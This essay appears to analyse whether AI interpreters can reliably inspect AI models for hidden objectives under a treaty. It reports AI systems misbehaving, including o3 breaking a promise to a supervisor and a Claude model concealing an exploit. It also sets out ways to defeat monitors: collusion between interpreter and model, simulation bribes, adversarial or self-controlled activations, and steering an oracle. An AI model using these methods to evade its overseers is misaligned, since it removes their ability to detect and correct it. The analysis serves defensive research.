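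| Favours collusion | Hinders collusion | One interpreter, one inspected model |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Favours it: there are two |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Mixed: an honest interpreter would ruin it, but there is only one to win over |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Favours it if both came from one base model |
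| Free communication | Narrow channels | Mixed: activations go one way only, but they carry a great deal |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | A single decision, mostly out of sight | Hinders it if the interpreter has no memory and the model never sees the report |
| All parties know the situation | They lack that knowledge | Unclear: the interpreter may infer the situation from the question |

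So the simplest inspection has the features Drexler would most want to avoid: few participants and, often, a shared origin. The state has more control over the other conditions, since it can keep the report from the inspected model, erase the interpreter's memory and leave background information out of the question it asks. Drexler thinks good engineering tends to produce the conditions that hinder collusion anyway, because people who want reliable answers will use several competing systems, add critics, and run a fixed model afresh on each problem.

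### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was not persuaded. Suppose 20 systems are all much smarter than the people in charge of them, and each would do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris for those people to expect that their arrangement will make the systems choose betrayal. The systems might not need to talk, because each could consider the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

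Two systems could collude even if their goals differed. If each wants control of the future for unrelated purposes, an even chance of getting it is worth 0.5 to each of them and being shut down is worth 0, so both gain from a deal. Setting the systems against each other would reliably prevent a deal only if their goals were exact opposites, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can train goals so precisely. An inspecting state would also need to know the model's hidden objective before it could build an interpreter with the opposite one.

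In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler answers that he claims only that *some* arrangements resist collusion. Pointing to one that fails doesn't refute this, and he thinks dismissing a promising approach takes "something like a theorem". He also objects to treating every intelligent system as a mind with goals. In his view, language models don't fit that picture, even though they have wide knowledge and can simulate agents.

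Yudkowsky grants that there will be no formal proof and that there must be 20 possible minds that wouldn't collude, but he is concerned with which minds people can actually produce with current training methods. He also grants that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but asks what anyone could do with them that would protect the world from stronger ones. That challenge has less force for treaty inspection, because an inspecting state only needs a system that can read activations well. It may still have some force if the inspected model is far more capable than any interpreter the state would trust.

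Yudkowsky's argument starts with systems that can all get an outcome they prefer. If the interpreter really has no preference between outcomes, it can't prefer any deal, however clever it is. The same goes for a later version of the argument in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. It imagines a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay them from a treasure chest to inform on each other's plots. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can seize the chest. This is a good reason not to rely on rewards to keep an interpreter honest, but an interpreter without goals wouldn't want the chest. Neither side settled whether an actual network can satisfy premise 2.

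### Copies, pairs and ensembles

Adam Jermyn, another participant in the exchange, thought collusion between copies of the same system reasonably likely, because a copy has no reason to betray another if it reasons that both will choose alike. He would feel much better if engineers could build systems that treat a copy as a separate agent, but he knew of no way to do it. LCDT, which cuts the link between an agent's choice and anyone else's, is one attempt to specify such reasoning. Bengio and colleagues share the concern about copies in their 2025 paper, because copies of one system may have the same goals by construction.

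Drexler accepts that copies need careful treatment. Even without any scheming, they give the same answer to the same input, and that answer may be deceptive. His advice is to count any number of copies as a single source of information. He adds that some constraints work on copies too:

- A narrow channel can keep them from sharing new knowledge that their plan depends on.
- Without a shared clock, they can't time their actions together.
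- Auditors can restart a copy from a saved state and question it many times in different ways, which makes some lies risky.

The last measure would suit an inspection well, since an interpreter has no way to know which of its many runs will count.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. He finds it convincing that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble of systems. He sides with Yudkowsky on unconstrained two-player games, such as AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. He expects the probability of collusion in such games to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent.

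An inspection by default involves a pair of models, the interpreter and the model it inspects, which puts it on the wrong side of davidad's line. This pair differs somewhat from the debaters he has in mind, who take turns and can respond to each other. An inspected model can't respond to anything once its activations have been recorded, so it would have to make any contribution to collusion before then.

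A state could also use several interpreters. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 20% chance of joining a cover-up. If five interpreters decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If the five are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 20%. Almost all the benefit therefore comes from independence, which is harder to achieve than adding interpreters. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a formal way to assess whether a group of AI systems is acting as a single agent, and gives conditions that rule this out. It suggests debate as an application. Proving that a set of interpreters meets such conditions would be useful, but the proof would concern their collective goals, and the same doctored activations could still fool all five independent interpreters.

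Davidad also likes to use AI where it can affect only the speed of an answer and not its correctness. In some search programs, an AI guesses where to look first, and ordinary software checks whatever the search finds. Part of an inspection could work like this. If an interpreter reports that a model will sabotage a power grid when it sees a certain phrase, the inspectors can enter the phrase and see what the model does. But they have no comparable way to check a report that the interpreter found nothing, which is also what a colluding interpreter would report.

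### An interpreter has to think about minds

Yudkowsky also objected that AIs assigned to detect each other's deceptions have to think about other minds and about deception as part of their job. He would rather have one AI that works on a single engineering problem and never thinks about minds, human or artificial. Its builders would fit its internals with an alarm that goes off if it begins to think about minds. They would take the alarm as a sign that their safety assumptions had failed and stop the research. He still expects this plan to fail, but considers it much safer than a set of AIs that watch each other.

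An interpreter is in that position because it needs some concept of scheming to recognise it in the inspected model. Yudkowsky's alarm would therefore go off during every competent inspection, and the inspectors would learn nothing from it.

This objection doesn't refute premise 2, because a system can understand deception without having a motive to deceive, just as a short-sighted system can describe a two-year plan without caring how it ends. But it does make being wrong about premise 2 more dangerous. An interpreter with a secret goal might hide it better than a system that knows only about bridge design, because the interpreter would have been trained on the subject of hidden goals and might know which internal patterns reveal them.

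A narrower alarm might still help. It could ignore thoughts about the inspected model's mind and go off only when the interpreter represents the inspectors or what will happen to its report. An interpreter that is just describing activations has little need to represent either. The distinction would be hard to draw in practice, particularly when the inspected model is thinking about inspectors, because an accurate interpreter would then have to represent them too. The alarm would also require a second interpreter to read the first one's activations.

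### Who checks the interpreter?

Premise 2 is a claim about what a neural network values, and using a second interpreter to confirm it raises the same question about the second. The state can end this regress only by establishing something about some interpreter without interpreting it. It could try to do so by testing the interpreter's behaviour or by relying on facts about how it is built and run.

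Behavioural tests are easy to run and both states can watch them, but they support only limited conclusions. If an interpreter passes 3,000 independent tests with no false report, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1% in inspections that resemble the tests. In the checking game, a one-episode test would have cleared every untrained agent, but all of them broke the rule within six episodes. Even after the training by Luo and colleagues, one pair approved each other's unverified work in its eighth episode. One of the two had followed the rule seven times and been marked wrong nearly every time, then noted that it might simply approve if the other did.

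Unlike those agents, an interpreter with a hidden objective might be trying to pass a test, and could save its false report for a real inspection. Bengio and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that studying networks' internals may detect deception but can't certify that there is none. They also warn that screening for deception may select for systems that hide it better.

If the software erases all memory between reports, no habit or agreement can build up from one report to the next, whatever the interpreter values and whether or not it cooperates. Cahyono's experiments support this, since a full wipe ended the behaviour in every pair. But the wipe has to be complete. When he removed only one part of the memory (the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts), the behaviour continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and removed part. Even a complete wipe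 doesn't remove a goal that training put in the weights.

A state could also require the interpreter to answer in one pass through its network, without writing out any reasoning first. This limits how many steps of planning it can do before answering, and keeps it from reasoning its way in writing to a looser reading of the rules, as the agents in the checking game did. But a network can do a fair amount of computation in one pass, and a learned tendency to deny certain things might need very little of it.

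The training rule that Bengio and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper could provide a different kind of guarantee. In principle, a state could check from training records that the developers followed the rule, without reading the finished network. However, the guarantee is limited to a single predictor and does not establish whether several interacting predictors would be safe. It also excludes adversarial queries, meaning questions designed to make the predictor go wrong. In a treaty inspection, the interpreter's input comes from a model that a rival state built, so the inspecting state has to expect such queries. An activation oracle would not qualify for the guarantee either, because it is built from a chat model.

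Small size gives the firmest guarantee. A linear probe for one layer has only a few thousand fitted numbers. Anyone who reads its code can see that it has no room for a plan or for a preference about the future, so nobody needs a second interpreter to check it for goals. An activation oracle built on a model with 8 billion weights is harder to check. Two rival states could confirm from the software that it has no memory and answers in one pass, but they would still have to take premise 2 largely on trust.

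## How a short-sighted interpreter could still be won over

A short-sighted interpreter may still want a high score for the report it is writing if its developers trained it by scoring its reports. Step 3 of the argument assumes that the inspected model has nothing to offer such an interpreter, because any favour would come too late for it to care about. But an agent that cares only about its present reward can still have reasons to turn down the obvious immediate reward. It might reason that similar agents make similar choices, or it might be unsure what situation it is in.

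### Similar agents choose alike

Xu and Hubinger's button, from *Open Problems with Myopia*, illustrates both. A short-sighted agent seems bound to press it for 1 point now, since the 10-point loss falls on the agent in the next episode (one self-contained round). However, the agent making the choice also has a predecessor, which faced the same button and probably reasoned in the same way. If the two always choose alike, the agent's total for the current episode is

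press: 1 − 10 = −9
refuse: 0

Refusing comes out 9 points better. The match doesn't have to be perfect, either. If the predecessor made the same choice with probability q, the expected totals are

press: 1 − 10q
refuse: −10(1 − q)

and refusing is better whenever q is above 0.55, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Whether an agent accepts this reasoning depends on its decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes. Its predecessor has already chosen, so pressing adds 1 point whatever the predecessor did, and the agent presses. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also considers what its choice is evidence of, so it should refuse.

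For an interpreter, pressing the button could correspond to telling the truth. Suppose reporting a hidden objective earns the interpreter 1 point but makes the inspectors so suspicious that they take 10 points off the next report. Each run of the interpreter would then be better off if the run before it had kept quiet. An interpreter that expects similar runs to make the same choice might therefore keep quiet, and the inspected model would benefit without having offered it anything.

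An interpreter could also favor the inspected model because the two are related. An activation oracle usually shares a base model with the network it reads, and a third model from the same base might grade the oracle's report. The oracle could take its own leniency toward the inspected model as evidence that related models, including its grader, are lenient too. The lenient grade would come in the current episode, so even a short-sighted oracle could be swayed by it.

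Some current models do reason this way about copies of themselves. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) gives an example from Kimi K2.6, a language model made by Moonshot AI. The prompt described two stalls at a fair, each run by a copy of Kimi reading the same instructions. Each copy gets 1 point if both hold their price and nothing if both cut it. If only one cuts, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Kimi first concluded that it should cut, because cutting scores more whatever the other stall does. It then reasoned that its copy would reach whatever conclusion it did, and held its price. When the experimenters asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory, which also recommends cooperating with a copy, in all 100 samples. Holding an opinion about decision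 theory is quite different from writing a false inspection report, but these models are clearly capable of the reasoning.

### An agent that does not know its situation

In a second version of the button, pressing gives 1 point now and takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. Suppose an agent doesn't know its step and thinks there is a probability p that it is past step 1,000. Its expected gain from pressing is 1 − 10p points, so it refuses if p is above 10%. A causal reasoner would refuse too, because the decision doesn't require reasoning about similar agents.

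Xu and Hubinger also consider players who are unsure which action will count as theirs. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Now suppose there is an even chance that someone swaps their actions before the scoring. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 0.5, the average of 2 and −1, while cooperating with one is still worth 1. Two entirely selfish players can therefore settle on cooperation. This case is hard to apply to an inspection, because an interpreter can tell which role it has from the question in its prompt.

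Uncertainty about the *setting* carries over much more easily. An inspecting state will want its tests to look exactly like real inspections, so that an interpreter can't behave well only in the tests. But an interpreter that can't distinguish a test from a real inspection also can't identify who is running it or which answer that party rewards.

### The simulation offer

A reader raised the following possibility in the discussion of LCDT, the decision rule under which an agent ignores its influence on other agents. Applied to inspection, it would work like this:

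1. The host state obtains a copy of the interpreter, or builds something close to it.
2. It runs 1,000 copies, each with the same activations and the same question as in the real inspection.
3. It gives a large reward to every copy that answers "no hidden objective".
4. The interpreter in the real inspection realises that someone might be doing this, and that it could be one of the copies.

If it is a copy, the false answer earns a reward immediately. LCDT doesn't prevent this, because the reward can come from a few lines of code that check the answer. The code is not an agent, so LCDT leaves the link from answer to reward in place.

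Suppose an honest answer pays 1 in the real inspection and nothing in a simulation, while a false answer pays nothing in the real inspection and R in a simulation. If p is the interpreter's probability of being in a simulation, the false answer is worth pR and the honest one is worth 1 − p. The false answer wins when

pR > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + R)

If R = 1,000, p only has to exceed about 0.1%, so an interpreter would have to be extremely sure of its situation to resist the offer.

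The threshold is much higher if the interpreter doesn't value enormous rewards. For R = 10 it is about 9%, and for R = 1 it is 50%. Training an interpreter to value no reward above the ordinary maximum might therefore help, depending on how the interpreter estimates p. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that anyone runs the 1,000 copies. If it gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more copies of itself, the thousand copies cancel out the one-in-a-thousand chance and p is about 50%. If it instead first estimates whether the simulations exist and only then which copy it is, p is at most 0.1%. With the first method, the host state can make up for a small reward by running more copies. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and nobody knows how to choose one for a neural network.

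The inspecting state could make a competing offer. Each test on a model organism in effect places a copy of the interpreter in a setting where honesty is rewarded. If the inspecting state runs more of these tests than the host state runs simulations, and offers as large a reward in each, honesty is the interpreter's better option. But the interpreter has to guess how many tests and simulations there are.

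A related example from Xu and Hubinger involves no outside party. An agent has two buttons. The first gives it 1 point and ends the environment, while the second takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the previous episode's agent. The agent may have a reason to press the second button even though it already seems to exist, because its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. If so, it has to press that button to come into existence. An interpreter could similarly suspect that its developers deploy only the versions that make no awkward findings.

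### Rewards from a rival state

*Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), an essay by Alex Mallen of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers AI systems that want reward. Outsiders could promise to reward such a system long after it acts, or to run simulated copies of it with different incentives, and developers can't stop them from making these promises. This challenges the usual assumption that such systems respond only to rewards their developers control. Mallen's examples of outsiders include a competing nation. In a treaty inspection, the host state is a competing nation with an obvious interest in the interpreter's answer.

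A short-sighted interpreter might still be swayed by a reward that arrives years later, unless its discount factor is exactly zero. Developers who score each report separately teach the interpreter to care about the score for *this report*, but that training doesn't specify when the score has to arrive. The interpreter might count a score that the host state enters ten years from now.

According to Mallen, a system that responds to such promises could act much like a schemer. It might hide its real tendencies and let attacks through when it monitors another AI. He expects that distant incentives mostly won't conflict with immediate ones, and thinks reward-seekers might follow the distant ones when the immediate ones are relatively weak. Immediate incentives may well be weak in an inspection, because the inspecting state usually can't check a report of "nothing found" and so can't base a reward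 on whether it is true.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also by Mallen, is more reassuring about the ordinary case. A monitor that seeks only its own reward has no straightforward incentive to collude with the model it watches, since hiding misbehaviour risks a low score and brings no benefit. It would readily report another reward-seeker. It would have a reason to collude if it expected the developers to lose power to someone who would reward past collusion. A promise of such a reward can be credible because keeping it takes almost no resources.

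Mallen thinks this could plausibly happen without any communication with the AI, though he is quite uncertain. He thinks the possibility will be most salient in high-stakes work, where an AI could reasonably suspect that many parties want to influence it. He says it is an open question whether reward-seeking models consider how their monitoring decisions affect who will later control their reward.

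### Do trained models want reward at all?

An offer of reward works only on a system that has reward as a goal. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* points out that a model which exploits a flawed test may just have learned a trick that scored well. It adds that, at the time, no experiments had shown models choosing actions *because* they maximise reward, except by tampering with the reward mechanism.

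Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since run such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) changes its behaviour. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers would be unreliable, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The team therefore trained two copies of the model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

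They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
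| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mostly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations in which the documents concerned harmless matters of style. Over training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version.

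One transcript shows something close to a bribe. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

These results make a bribable interpreter more plausible than it was in 2025. An interpreter built from a heavily trained chat model might inherit the tendency to work for the grader. But the invented documents described the model's ordinary grader, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would work for a distant one. The model might also want reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, in which case the interpreter would not be short-sighted. A simulation offer would appeal to a model that wants reward for its own sake,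 and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from Apollo Research, suggests that current models are more likely to want it that way than as a means.

An inspecting state could use the same method on its interpreter. It would train one copy on documents in which graders reward "nothing found" and another on documents in which they reward findings, then give both copies the same activations. If the reports differ, the interpreter is tailoring them to what graders reward.

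### Training can remove cooperation but not doubt about the setting

Ordinary reinforcement learning works against cooperation between similar agents. The Kimi experimenters continued training the model on games like the one with the stalls. They scored each run by how many points its choice would earn, on average, against the other runs in its group, then strengthened the choices that scored above the group's average. If a share c of the runs cooperate, the scores in a large group are

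cooperate: 2c − 1
defect: 2c
group average: c

When 80% of runs cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.6, a defector 1.6 and the average run 0.8. Training therefore weakens cooperation until every run defects and scores 0. Each run would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. The effect extended to a set of 130 abstract questions, where 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal view and only 2 moved the other way. So training an interpreter against copies of itself might remove the first route around short-sightedness. The experimenters note that pressure toward causal reasoning may be much weaker and noisier in more general training, and that other training might easily override its effects.

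A March 2026 post by Redwood Research makes the same argument for reward-seekers in general. Training would remove a reward-seeker's habit of giving up present reward to cooperate with other episodes. The post also acknowledges that an agent could fake causal reasoning during training, just as it could fake good values. Selection between whole models is another exception. If developers train several interpreters and keep the one whose runs do best as a group, they may favour cooperation between the runs. Comparing saved versions of a model before release is a mild form of this.

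Training does much less to protect against the simulation offer. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects reinforcement learning to teach reward-seekers to defect against their copies, but remains concerned about simulations. During training, an agent that does whatever its possible simulators would reward usually also does what its trainers reward, because its trainers are the ones running it. This reasoning loses it no reward, so training has little or nothing to correct. The agent would act differently only later, when it believes that someone else is more likely to be running it.

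Xu and Hubinger suggest giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. Such an agent would always defect against its copies, cheat on deals of this kind, never wonder who or where it is, and never turn itself into an agent that behaves otherwise. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent using it would choose to modify itself, because agents that can make these deals often do better. Another commenter thinks building an agent with a "dumb" decision theory would be about as hard as giving an AI the right values. Its developers would have to give it a quite specific belief about its origins, because an agent that is merely certain of its situation could be certain that it is in a simulation.

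Mallen proposes training the interpreter to respond only to its developers' incentives. In one version, developers train several copies in situations that look identical but have rewards designed by different people, then deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own rewards. The aim is to teach the interpreter to act according to who sets the reward.

### Interpreters with nothing to gain, or no grasp of the offer

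An interpreter without goals avoids these problems because the model has nothing to offer it. If it estimates the probability that a model has a hidden objective, a promise of reward for answering "no" is a fact about the world that has no bearing on its answer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system can also earn high reward throughout training without ever representing reward, and an offer of reward would not influence such a system. It is hard to know that one has such a system, particularly when the interpreter started as a chat model that has had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

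Even an interpreter that seeks reward has to understand the offer before it can accept it. It has to consider that it might be in a simulation, then guess who would run one and which answer they would reward. A linear probe can't represent any of these ideas. Redwood Research expects manipulation through incentives to become a problem only once AI systems are more generally intelligent and can reflect on why they do what they do.

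An activation oracle falls somewhere in between. Its base model was probably trained on text about simulation arguments. But Kimi decided to cooperate only after pages of written reasoning, in which it switched positions several times. An oracle that has to answer without first writing out its reasoning may not reach the same decision. The inspected model could do some of this reasoning for it, though, if the activations the oracle reads already represent the offer.

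## Misleading inputs hidden in the inspected model

An offer works only on an interpreter that wants something. A misleading input can work on one that wants nothing, because an interpreter's report depends on what it reads, and the inspected model supplies what it reads:

report = f(a, q)

The interpreter's report depends on the activations copied from the inspected model, the inspectors' question, and the calculation the interpreter performs. The inspecting state controls the question and the calculation. Removing the interpreter's goals changes the calculation, but anyone who can shape the activations can still influence the report.

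Researchers call an input *adversarial* when a person or process has shaped it so that a network produces the wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice, which make an image classifier name the wrong object. The classifier can be fooled this way even though it has no goals.

Even a linear probe can be misled this way, because many different activations get the same score. A probe trained to detect deception learns whatever pattern accompanied deception in its training examples, so it misses deception that doesn't produce that pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that probes detect correlations, which may not be what causes a model's behaviour.

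### Who or what shapes the activations

Misleading activations could come from the host state, from the inspected model itself, or from a training process that nobody designed to produce them.

| Source | Knowledge of the interpreter it requires | Does anyone intend the result? |
|---|---|---|
| The host state plants them | Enough to predict its mistakes, from a copy or a similar interpreter | Yes, the host state |
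| The inspected model plans them | That something may be reading its activations, and roughly what it looks for | The model does; the host state may not know |
| Training selects for them | None, so long as the interpreter's verdicts affect which versions survive | No |

The host state has the most freedom to plant misleading inputs, since it decides how to train the model and can practise on its own interpreters before any inspector arrives. Its engineers could train in both an objective and the activations that disguise it. The model wouldn't need to cooperate or to represent those activations as a disguise.

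To mislead an interpreter unaided, a model has to control its own activations, and there is some evidence that models can. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by prompting a range of open-weight models to control their activations, with no extra training. The models varied in ability, but some could evade simple probes, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

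*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found tighter limits. In one experiment, models wrote sentences of their own choosing to push a readout of their activations up or down. Some moved it considerably, but access to their own activations gave them no significant advantage over outside models that wrote the sentences for them, so they may have just picked suitable words. In the other, the researchers fixed the sentence so that only the model's internal processing could move the readout, and three of ten models did move it. In both papers, the researchers asked the model to try. A scheming model would have to decide to do this by itself and guess what the interpreter was looking for.

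Selection by training requires no such guess and could happen in a well-meaning laboratory. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers commonly use these readers to audit models before release. In one audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The reader described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. After such a finding, a developer would naturally retrain the model and run the reader again.

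Suppose that each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing a bad aim and a 10% chance of leaving the aim in place but changing the activations so that the reader misses it. Otherwise the reader raises the alarm again and the developer tries another round. The process stops when the reader reports nothing, and the chance that the aim is still there is

0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 25%

The figures are illustrative, but nobody in the example wanted to fool the reader. An inspecting state could set up the same process by letting a host state retrain and resubmit every model that fails.

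### An interpreter can learn what people would believe

An interpreter's training can also cause it to be misled. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they know the right answer.

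Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, showing the room with the diamond in place. The predictor has to represent the screen to forecast the video correctly. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator therefore answers "no", while the simulator answers "yes" because a person would be fooled. If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, the simulator scores better than the translator because it copies the mistake.

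An interpreter trained on experts' judgments could go wrong in the same way. It might learn to report what an expert would conclude from the inspected model's visible behaviour. A scheming model behaves well, so the interpreter would report that it has no hidden objective. The interpreter would have no goal of deceiving anyone, and it might have answered every training question correctly.

Model organisms should help, because the experimenters know which objective they implanted. Christiano and colleagues consider a close equivalent, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then writes the correct answers. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer fails this test, because the tricks fool that observer. But the reporter can instead learn to imitate an observer who checks for the hundred or so tricks that a human operator might think of.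 It would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows. Similarly, an interpreter trained on implanted objectives may learn to find only the kinds that people think to implant.

Restricting the reporter to a single question also doesn't guarantee that it learns to translate what the predictor knows rather than simulate a human's answer. The restriction seems to favour translation, because a translator then needs only a few concepts while a simulator still needs a whole model of human reasoning. But translation gets harder as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the difficulty of simulating a human stays about the same. Past some point, simulation could be easier to learn.

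These failures are possibilities rather than forecasts, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor thinks, and so reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible failure. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews a later contest that drew 197 proposals, and gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. Existing oracles, at least, do more than simulate a human reader. The first activation oracles sometimes named a Taboo model's secret word, which a person could not have known from only the prompt and the model's harmless reply.

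### Rewarding an interpreter for leaving nothing out

The reader in a natural language autoencoder earns reward when a second network can rebuild the activation from the reader's description, so for most of its training it has no human answers to imitate. It starts by training on summaries that another AI wrote, which may leave some bias. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) suggests that this reward could make the reader more honest than the model it reads. If the inspected model is thinking about deceiving someone, a description that omits this should make the activation harder to rebuild, which lowers the reader's reward. The inspected model has no such incentive when someone asks it what it is thinking.

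Researchers tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model's builders had given it documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents using an autoencoder could identify the underlying motive without seeing any of the model's training data, which agents could not reliably do with earlier tools.

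This is good evidence that a model can hide something in its words without hiding it from an interpreter that reads its activations. It is weaker evidence when someone has shaped those activations to mislead. The interpreter has an incentive to describe the activations fully, but a full description of misleading activations is still misleading.

The incentive to be complete still allows omissions. The readers captured 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, so leaving out an aim that accounts for a thousandth of it would barely lower that share. The choice of layer also affected what the readers left out. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular biases but never the motive that connected them.

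Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify something and still be false. "The doctor by the window" may pick out the right person at a party even if she is a lawyer. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested one publicly released reader and found that the rebuilt activation depended on as little as about 2% of the specific claims in its descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harms the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims.

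Dingeto proposes changing the inspected model instead, by training it to keep chosen content easy for simple probes to find. With this training, a probe ranked the reader's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without it. A treaty could require similar training, but the host state would do it, and someone would have to name the content in advance.

A hidden objective has to leave a trace somewhere in a model's activations. If the activations matched those of an honest model at every layer and on every input, the outputs would match too, and the objective would have no effect. But inspectors see only some layers on some inputs, so they may miss the trace.

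### Could a schemer steer the report from inside the interpreter?

An interpreter that represents a schemer's plan may also represent the schemer. For the represented schemer to steer the report, the interpreter would have to model it in enough detail to infer that inspectors are reading it and which answer would help it. The interpreter would then have to base its answer on that conclusion rather than just report it.

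This last step is less far-fetched for an activation oracle than it sounds. The software adds the inspected model's activations to the oracle's own. Karvonen and colleagues call these added numbers a "steering vector", because researchers use the same operation to change what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it on Claude Opus 4.6 as the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time the model switched to a rhyme about a mouse. An oracle is almost a copy of the model it inspects, so an activation that means "keep this from the user" might push the oracle to keep it from the inspectors.

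So far this doesn't seem to happen much. Karvonen and colleagues also used models that act on the user's gender but deny knowing it. An oracle with only the narrower training from earlier work still reported the gender correctly 91% of the time at its best training setting, but only 65% at the next best. These models had learned to deny knowledge to users but not to influence an oracle, so the results don't rule out such influence.

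The reader in a natural language autoencoder is even closer to the inspected model, because it starts as a copy of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the reader for their biased model from that model, and say they would do the same in a real audit. This helps because the reader starts with some knowledge of what the model learned, but a reader built from a scheming model may also keep that model's aims. An inspecting state could build the reader from a version saved before the suspect training, but the reader would then lack some of that knowledge.

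Giving the interpreter less to read should also help. The interpreter in a natural language autoencoder receives one activation at a time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this leaves it less able to draw further inferences. One activation also provides little from which to reconstruct a scheming agent. An activation oracle can receive a sequence of activations, which is more informative but gives a scheming model more places to hide misleading inputs.

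### Fixing the weights first, and keeping the interpreter secret

A host state can't train its model against an interpreter that doesn't exist yet. The inspecting state could therefore wait to build its interpreter until the host state has committed to the exact weights, for instance by handing over a digital fingerprint that would change if any weight changed. This order rules out activations tailored to that interpreter, whether the host state planted them or training selected them. Keeping the interpreter secret serves the same purpose, and works even if the interpreter was built before the model.

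Both measures assume that learning to evade one interpreter doesn't help much with evading another. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), language models that had learned to evade one set of probes also evaded probes that the experimenters fitted after freezing the models. A model can also adjust its activations in response to a prompt even when its weights are fixed, as the models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* did. Inspectors can reduce that risk by not mentioning the interpreter in their prompts.

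Building the interpreter last also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours, for the main training stage of a reader for a model with 27 billion weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new reader for each altered copy of a model would take more compute than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a reader still works on lightly retrained copies of its original model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model tested. But a reused reader existed before the new weights did, so the host state could have trained them against it. Activation oracles take less compute to train, and building a fresh one for each inspection may be realistic.

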